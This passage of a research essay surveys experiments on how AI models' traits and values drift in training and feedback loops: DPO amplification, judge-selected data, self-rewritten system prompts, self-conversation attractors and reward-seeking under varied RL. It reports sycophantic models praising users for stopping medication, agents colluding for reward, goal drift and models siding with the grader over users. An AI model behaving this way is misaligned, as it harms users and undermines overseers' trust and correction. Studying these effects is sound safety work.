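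Zhao and colleagues limited the spread of the goblin habit by adding a KL penalty for changing how the model behaves without a system prompt. The share of answers mentioning goblins fell to about 5% under other prompts but stayed the same under the training prompt.

Filtering out creature words may not remove the habit either. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait. The effect varied between traits and was nearly absent in one of the models tested. If it applies to verbal habits, answers from a model with the goblin habit could pass it on even if they never mention goblins.

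### An outweighed check and a missing one

When OpenAI trained GPT-4o, it had a check on flattery but outweighed it. It apparently had no check on the goblins, because nobody had thought to measure creature words before the habit appeared. A reward that scores answers one at a time also doesn't fall with repetition, so a model gets as much reward for the thousandth goblin as for the first, though only the first may be charming. Sinha and colleagues' correction would reduce the reward for repetition by dividing an answer's reward by how often the model already gives it, but it would work here only if someone had already decided to measure how often goblins appeared.

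The goblin habit is very weak evidence about values. OpenAI counted words, and word counts can't show whether a model values goblins or just uses the word often. A model that calls a software bug a "little goblin" can still diagnose it correctly and recommend the same repair. Better evidence would be a model that gave something up to write about goblins, for example by choosing a long task about folklore over a short one about tax.

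Sycophancy is closer to a value because it changes the advice people get. But OpenAI says that its new system prompt removed much of the harm before the company restored the old model, so at least part of the flattery was a default that instructions could override. Sycophancy can also make outputs more varied. A sycophantic model would give opposite answers to a supporter and an opponent of the same tax, while a model that ignored their opinions would give both the same answer. Sycophancy may have narrowed the considerations behind each answer by giving approval more weight than accuracy, but OpenAI published no measure of that.

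## Tests of whether models' values drift in closed loops, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's account of the goblins did not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of recycled answers. An experiment can separate such causes by deliberately giving a model a trait, putting the model in a loop, and measuring the trait after every round.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, did this with seven traits. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, like pressing a lift button that is already lit.) The traits were:

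- bliss, a mystical and gushing tone
- superstitious optimism, which the researchers call "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- a low opinion of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, which the model learned from examples of reckless financial advice

Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned an open model on a small set of examples that showed one trait. They then trained each new model on the previous model's outputs. GPT-4o-mini rated how strongly each model's answers to 12 questions showed the trait, on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

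| Training in each cycle | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the previous model's answers | Original model | Traits mostly persisted or faded |
| Imitate documents the previous model wrote | Original model | Amplification in 12 of 270 trials |
| Prefer the previous model's answers to the original's (DPO) | Previous model | Reliable amplification of several traits |
| Prefer the previous model's answers to the original's (DPO) | Original model | Almost no amplification |

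Amplification through imitation was rare and sensitive to small changes in the setup. The lucky trait grew when the researchers used 24 examples to create it and trained each later model on 30 or 40 answers. When they used 26 examples, it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. Larger training sets mostly kept traits steady, and bliss lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing.

Roe and colleagues also reran cases in which imitating answers had amplified a trait. When they kept the first model and changed only the later random choices, amplification returned in 43 of 170 runs, 36 of which involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, amplification returned in only 1 of 170. The second figure probably exaggerates how fragile amplification is, because retraining often failed to produce the trait. For hopelessness, 14 examples had barely any effect and 18 made the trait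 very strong, so small random differences could leave the retrained model without a trait to amplify.

Imitation tends to weaken a trait slightly. Suppose the original model scores 20 for a trait, the first altered model scores 70, and each new model's score moves 90% of the way from the original's score to that of its training data. The score falls to 65 after one cycle and about 37 after ten. Perfect copying would keep the score at 70, so amplification requires something that pushes the trait beyond its level in the data.

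DPO supplies that push because it trains a model to favour one answer over another. Here the favoured answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, so training pushed the model further in whatever direction the two already differed. Starting from the previous model adds a new step in that direction each cycle, while restarting from the original roughly repeats the last step. The reference model for the KL penalty also changed each cycle, so the penalty set no fixed limit on drift. Continuing from the previous model was not enough by itself to cause amplification, since the researchers found none when they did this but trained the model to imitate documents.

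In the DPO runs on bliss and luck, early models scored about the same as the original, but some later ones reached an extreme. A developer who tested for the trait after the first update would have found no problem. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment hardly grew at all.

These DPO runs assume that users always prefer the newest model's answers to the original's. Roe and colleagues accept that real users might stop preferring a trait once it became extreme, as ChatGPT's users did with flattery. The experiment therefore shows what can happen without that correction.

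### A stronger trait with more varied wording

As the lucky trait grew under DPO, the models' wording at first became more varied. Roe and colleagues measured this with the branching factor, the effective number of options for the next token, averaged over an answer. The branching factor rose in every run in which the trait grew, so they argue that trait amplification is distinct from mode collapse.

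That is right about the wording. But the branching factor has the same weakness that readers found in Conjecture's test of OpenAI's models, since a model can tell people to trust their luck in fifty different ways and still give them all the same advice. Even so, the result is a reason not to use one measure in place of the other, because a trait can grow while outputs become more varied, and repeated sampling can narrow outputs when no preference is growing.

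In three of the runs with weak KL penalties, the branching factor later fell sharply and the answers stopped making sense. Amplification through imitation usually damaged answers even more. One lucky model eventually wrote almost only emojis, and a misaligned one produced short, repetitive insults. GPT-4o-mini still rated the blissful DPO models as fairly coherent, but their sentences became very short.

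Roe and colleagues see this loss of coherence as a natural brake, since an amplified model also becomes less useful. But incoherence doesn't itself reduce the trait, so the brake works only if somebody notices. It is also weakest for sycophancy, where it may be needed most. As sycophancy grew, the models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

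Restarting each cycle from the original model is the clearest remedy in these experiments. Only one DPO setting still produced amplification after a restart. It combined a large dataset with a learning rate that never fell, and the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. However, restarting discards any useful changes from earlier cycles unless developers can train them in again. It also leaves the training data unchanged. Bliss persisted through 20 cycles of restarts because it was passed on through the data, and OpenAI's goblins could have reached GPT-5.5 in the same way.

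### When a judge chooses what the model learns

In the imitation loops, no one selected the best answers for training. Ferbach and colleagues had proved that selection can keep amplifying a preference through the data alone, so restarting the model may not help if a judge picks each new model's training data. Experiments on "value dynamics" in 2026 measured how fast this amplification happens.

The researcher fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favor either risky gambles or insecure code. The first leaning was measured by the share of answers that chose the gamble, and the second by how the model described its own coding habits. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, and a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it ranked highest. The researcher then trained the model on the kept answers and measured the leaning again on new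 prompts.

Two measurements made before the judge's choice take effect predict most of what follows. The spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' scores for the value. The agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences, from −1 to 1. The rule is

shift per round ≈ spread × agreement

With an agreement of 0.5, a spread of 0.3 shifts the value by 0.15, while a spread of 0.05 shifts it by only 0.025. If the judge penalizes the value, the agreement is negative and the value falls.

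Animal breeders use similar arithmetic. If they breed only from the cows that give the most milk, the next generation's yield depends on how far those cows exceed the herd's average and on how much of that difference their calves inherit. In these loops, the model inherited nearly all of the difference, since its new value was close to the average of the answers the judge had kept. The formula probably needs no extra constant because the judge kept two of six answers. If scores follow a bell curve and the judge ranks purely by the value, the best two of six average about 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to 1. Keeping only the best one would give about 1.27, so a judge that keeps fewer answers should move the value faster.

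Spread multiplied by agreement explained about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from all six. Measurements from the first round alone predicted a run's final value with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change.

Values moved mostly in the first few rounds and then levelled off, because drift depends on variety in a model's answers and also reduces it. The spread is 0.5 when a model chooses the gamble in half of its answers, 0.3 when it does so in 90%, and 0.1 when it does so in 99%. With an agreement of 0.2, the shift per round falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and then 0.02.

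A value that has stopped moving may therefore already be close to one extreme. The model may have too few different answers left for the judge to choose between, and no restoring force has stopped the value. In one experiment, the researcher added answers from the base model to a set that had become uniform, and the value began to move again in the direction the judge favoured. Unlike fresh data that goes straight into training, these answers did not pull the model back towards its starting point, because the judge still decided which of them it learned from.

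By contrast, when the researcher took a run in which the taste for gambling had almost reached its maximum and switched to a judge that always preferred the safest answer, the taste for gambling fell. This result and the one from restarting with fresh answers each come from a single experiment, so they are suggestive at best.

Most of the remaining forecasting error came from changes in the judge's agreement, which depends on the answers it is judging. In one set of runs that differed only in their random choices, some values rose and others fell. All the loops were short. A model that describes itself as a careless programmer may also still write safe code. The rule usefully describes how selection changes a measured tendency, but it doesn't establish that the tendency is a value.

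### Models that rewrite their own instructions

A model can also change its instructions without any retraining. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models from 2024 and 2025 the tools to rewrite their own system prompts. Each model began with an empty prompt. It drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or declared that it had finished. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

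The models worked under three kinds of instruction. One gave them no goal, another asked them to make themselves happier, and the third asked them to make themselves better, by whatever standard they chose. Stroganov ran each combination of model and instruction three times, for 54 runs in all. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each stopped on their own in all nine runs. Grok-4 did so in six, GPT-5.1 in four, Gemini-3 Pro in two and GPT-4o in one. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101, and it still hadn't stopped.

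For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs, usually from the first version. No model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point removed from its prompt every word for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. GPT-4o and Gemini added such words about as often as they removed them, while the Claude models tended to shorten their prompts. In one Sonnet run, the prompt shrank from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

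The shorter prompt names fewer values, but this is weak evidence that Sonnet had fewer. The loop could not change the model's weights, which store what it learned in training, so a model that deleted "helpful" from its prompt was still trained to be helpful. Sonnet tested the shorter prompt against a 50-word version and found no loss of ability.

The weights seem to have anchored the models' values. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, and each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's. The final value words also overlapped modestly more between runs of the same model than between runs of different models, averaging 0.59 against 0.48. The experiment didn't test the goal preservation that Omohundro predicted, because the models couldn't alter the training that produced their values.

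Gemini's runs on happiness moved in a loose cycle. One version described itself as a Weaver who joined threads together. A later one called itself a Gardener and complained that a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. The Resonator that followed found gardening too much of a responsibility, and the Weaver eventually came back. Each version had a narrow theme, but no theme took over permanently because each version tended to criticize the one before it.

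The instruction to pursue happiness also changed whom the prompts were about. Averaged across models, 99% of the versions written for self-improvement mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those written for happiness. This difference followed from what the researcher had asked for. It doesn't necessarily show a loss of concern for other people, because a prompt that doesn't mention users may still produce a model that treats them well.

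The main limitation is that Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved with them over time. In a smaller check, models compared answers written under successive versions of their own prompts, without knowing which version had produced which answer. In 20 comparisons from GPT-4o's runs, the judge could never reliably tell which answer was better, although GPT-4o had described its changes as major advances. GPT-5.1's new versions produced worse answers in eight of 18 comparisons and better ones in three. How much a model's stated values change is therefore not a reliable guide to how much its behaviour changes.

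### Two copies of a model in conversation

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each reply becomes the other's next input. In its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic named a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that a system tends to end up in from many starting points. According to a passage quoted by IFLScience, most conversations had moved to cosmic unity or collective consciousness by 30 turns, often with Sanskrit, emojis or silence. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Bowman and Fish in *Claude Finds God*, called the process a kind of feedback loop.

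The explanation is plausible. If each copy slightly favours a topic and builds on what the other has just written, a small leaning could grow over 30 turns. Like Olds's rats, the models also had very little else to do, in a bare environment with no task and nobody to interrupt them.

Giving models a task made the pattern less common but didn't remove it. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's finding that models reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests, which gave them specific tasks or roles. Anthropic also wrote that it had not intentionally trained Claude to behave this way.

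Later experiments found that the destination depends on the model. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes tests with 200 conversations per model, each lasting 30 turns:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | "Performativity" | 46% |

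Sonnet 4's most common topic had a 72% share, which means it had fewer than two effective topics by the formula that Hou and Tang used for puzzle answers. Opus 4 had at least 2.9. Conversations between two copies of a model can therefore narrow to very different degrees, and newer models don't all drift to the same subject.

This is narrowing in the models' outputs, and it disappears when a new conversation starts. Training on the transcripts would not necessarily make it permanent, since the bliss trait rarely grew through imitation in Roe and colleagues' experiments. As with the goblins, we would have better evidence that models value discussing consciousness if they gave something up to do it.

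### Drift during a task

Agents that keep a record of their actions face a similar loop, because their earlier choices are part of the input for later ones. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to use a calculating tool for difficult maths. They then let it solve up to five easy problems and kept its choices and rewards in its prompt.

The agent lost 0.5 units more by using the tool than by reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. Skipping the tool was usually sensible at first, but the agent carried the habit over to hard problems. After five easy problems, a version trained by reinforcement learning used the tool 17% of the time, down from 57%, and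 its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59% to 45%.

This is preference amplification in choices, though it partly reflects learning from an unrepresentative sample. A history that included failures on hard problems might have corrected it. In another of Han and colleagues' experiments, eight agents could collude for a higher reward if enough of them joined in. Collusion spread when the required number was two or four. When it was six or eight, early attempts failed and discouraged later ones. Failure can therefore stop the loop if it comes early enough.

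Roland Pihlakas has tested whether agents can keep several quantities in balance, which is closer to testing breadth of goals. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* (Pihlakas, 2025) describes two kinds of test. In one, more of each quantity is always better but with diminishing returns, so the best strategy is to increase them together. In the other, each quantity has a target and too much is harmful, as with body temperature. Random events sometimes push the quantities off target, and the right response may be to wait.

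Pihlakas reports that language models "occasionally" start well, then switch to maximizing one quantity while neglecting the rest, and continue even when the rewards become negative. The instructions set a target and the rewards punish excess, so these tests include both satiation and correction, but both lose their effect, much as restoring forces do in alcohol dependence.

Pihlakas suspects that models copy the pattern of their own recent actions, so that a few increases in a row lead to more. This would be a much simpler cause than a change in goals. An older experiment offers some support. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues asked models acting as stock traders to pursue either profit or low emissions, then put them under pressure to do the opposite. All four models drifted to some extent, and more so as they became more prone to pattern-matching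 in long contexts. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

Pihlakas proposes a test that could separate the explanations by showing the agent only the current quantities, without its earlier actions. If the agent then restored the balance, the problem would be that it copies those actions. If it pushed the largest quantity even higher, the behavior would be harder to dismiss as imitation.

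### Whether varied training protects breadth

Training a model on many different tasks should help keep its abilities and outputs varied, but it could narrow its motives. This is because trying to please the grader can earn rewards in every task, while a habit such as "write short functions" earns them only in some.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) models mathematically why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, where reward-seeking can take over if training is varied enough, even if it starts out very unlikely.

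A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a local habit in each environment starts 1,000 times as likely as reward-seeking. Training consists of 100 updates, split equally among the environments, and each update multiplies the weight of every strategy that succeeds in that update's environment by 1.1. Each local habit grows only during updates in its own environment, while reward-seeking grows during all 100.

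| Number of environments | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 84% |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related pattern for models trained on problems with checkable answers. In its equations, which resemble those for competing species, a correct strategy can become less common because it is less general than competing strategies.

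A model whose only goal was high scores could still seem to have broad interests. If ten graders each rewarded something different, it would produce ten kinds of answer. Its effective number of outputs would be 10, even though it had only one motive.

Varied environments don't favour reward-seeking over every other motive, however, because wanting to do what the user intends also works in many of them. In the calculation, that motive would grow just as quickly as reward-seeking wherever graders rewarded it. The two lead to different behaviour only when the grader rewards something other than what the user intends.

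*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests whether models try to please their grader. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain style of code and begins to use it, the model may be trying to please the grader or may assume that users like the style too. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, taken from different stages of reinforcement learning, and found that later versions sided with the grader more often.

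This test gives better evidence about motives than counting similar answers does, because it changes what a model believes about the grader and checks whether its behaviour changes too. But it tracks only one training run and doesn't compare varied training with uniform training, so the prediction about variety is still based mainly on theory.

*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models how changing conditions can preserve a mixture of actions. Copies in a lineage of agents, such as successive versions of one system, choose between two actions. In each generation, people reward only one action, and every copy faces the same conditions. If all the copies choose the unrewarded action, the lineage ends.

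If people reward the first action in 80% of generations, a lineage that always takes it has an 11% chance of surviving ten generations. When both actions produce the same number of new copies on success, the lineage grows fastest in the long run by taking the first action 80% of the time and the second 20%. The mixture survives because a lineage that always takes the same action eventually dies out. Ordinary training rarely works this way, because a model that fails in one environment usually gets a lower score and continues to the next.

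The shift towards the grader may not be a general result of reinforcement learning either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so the two results don't show whether the variety of their training caused the difference.
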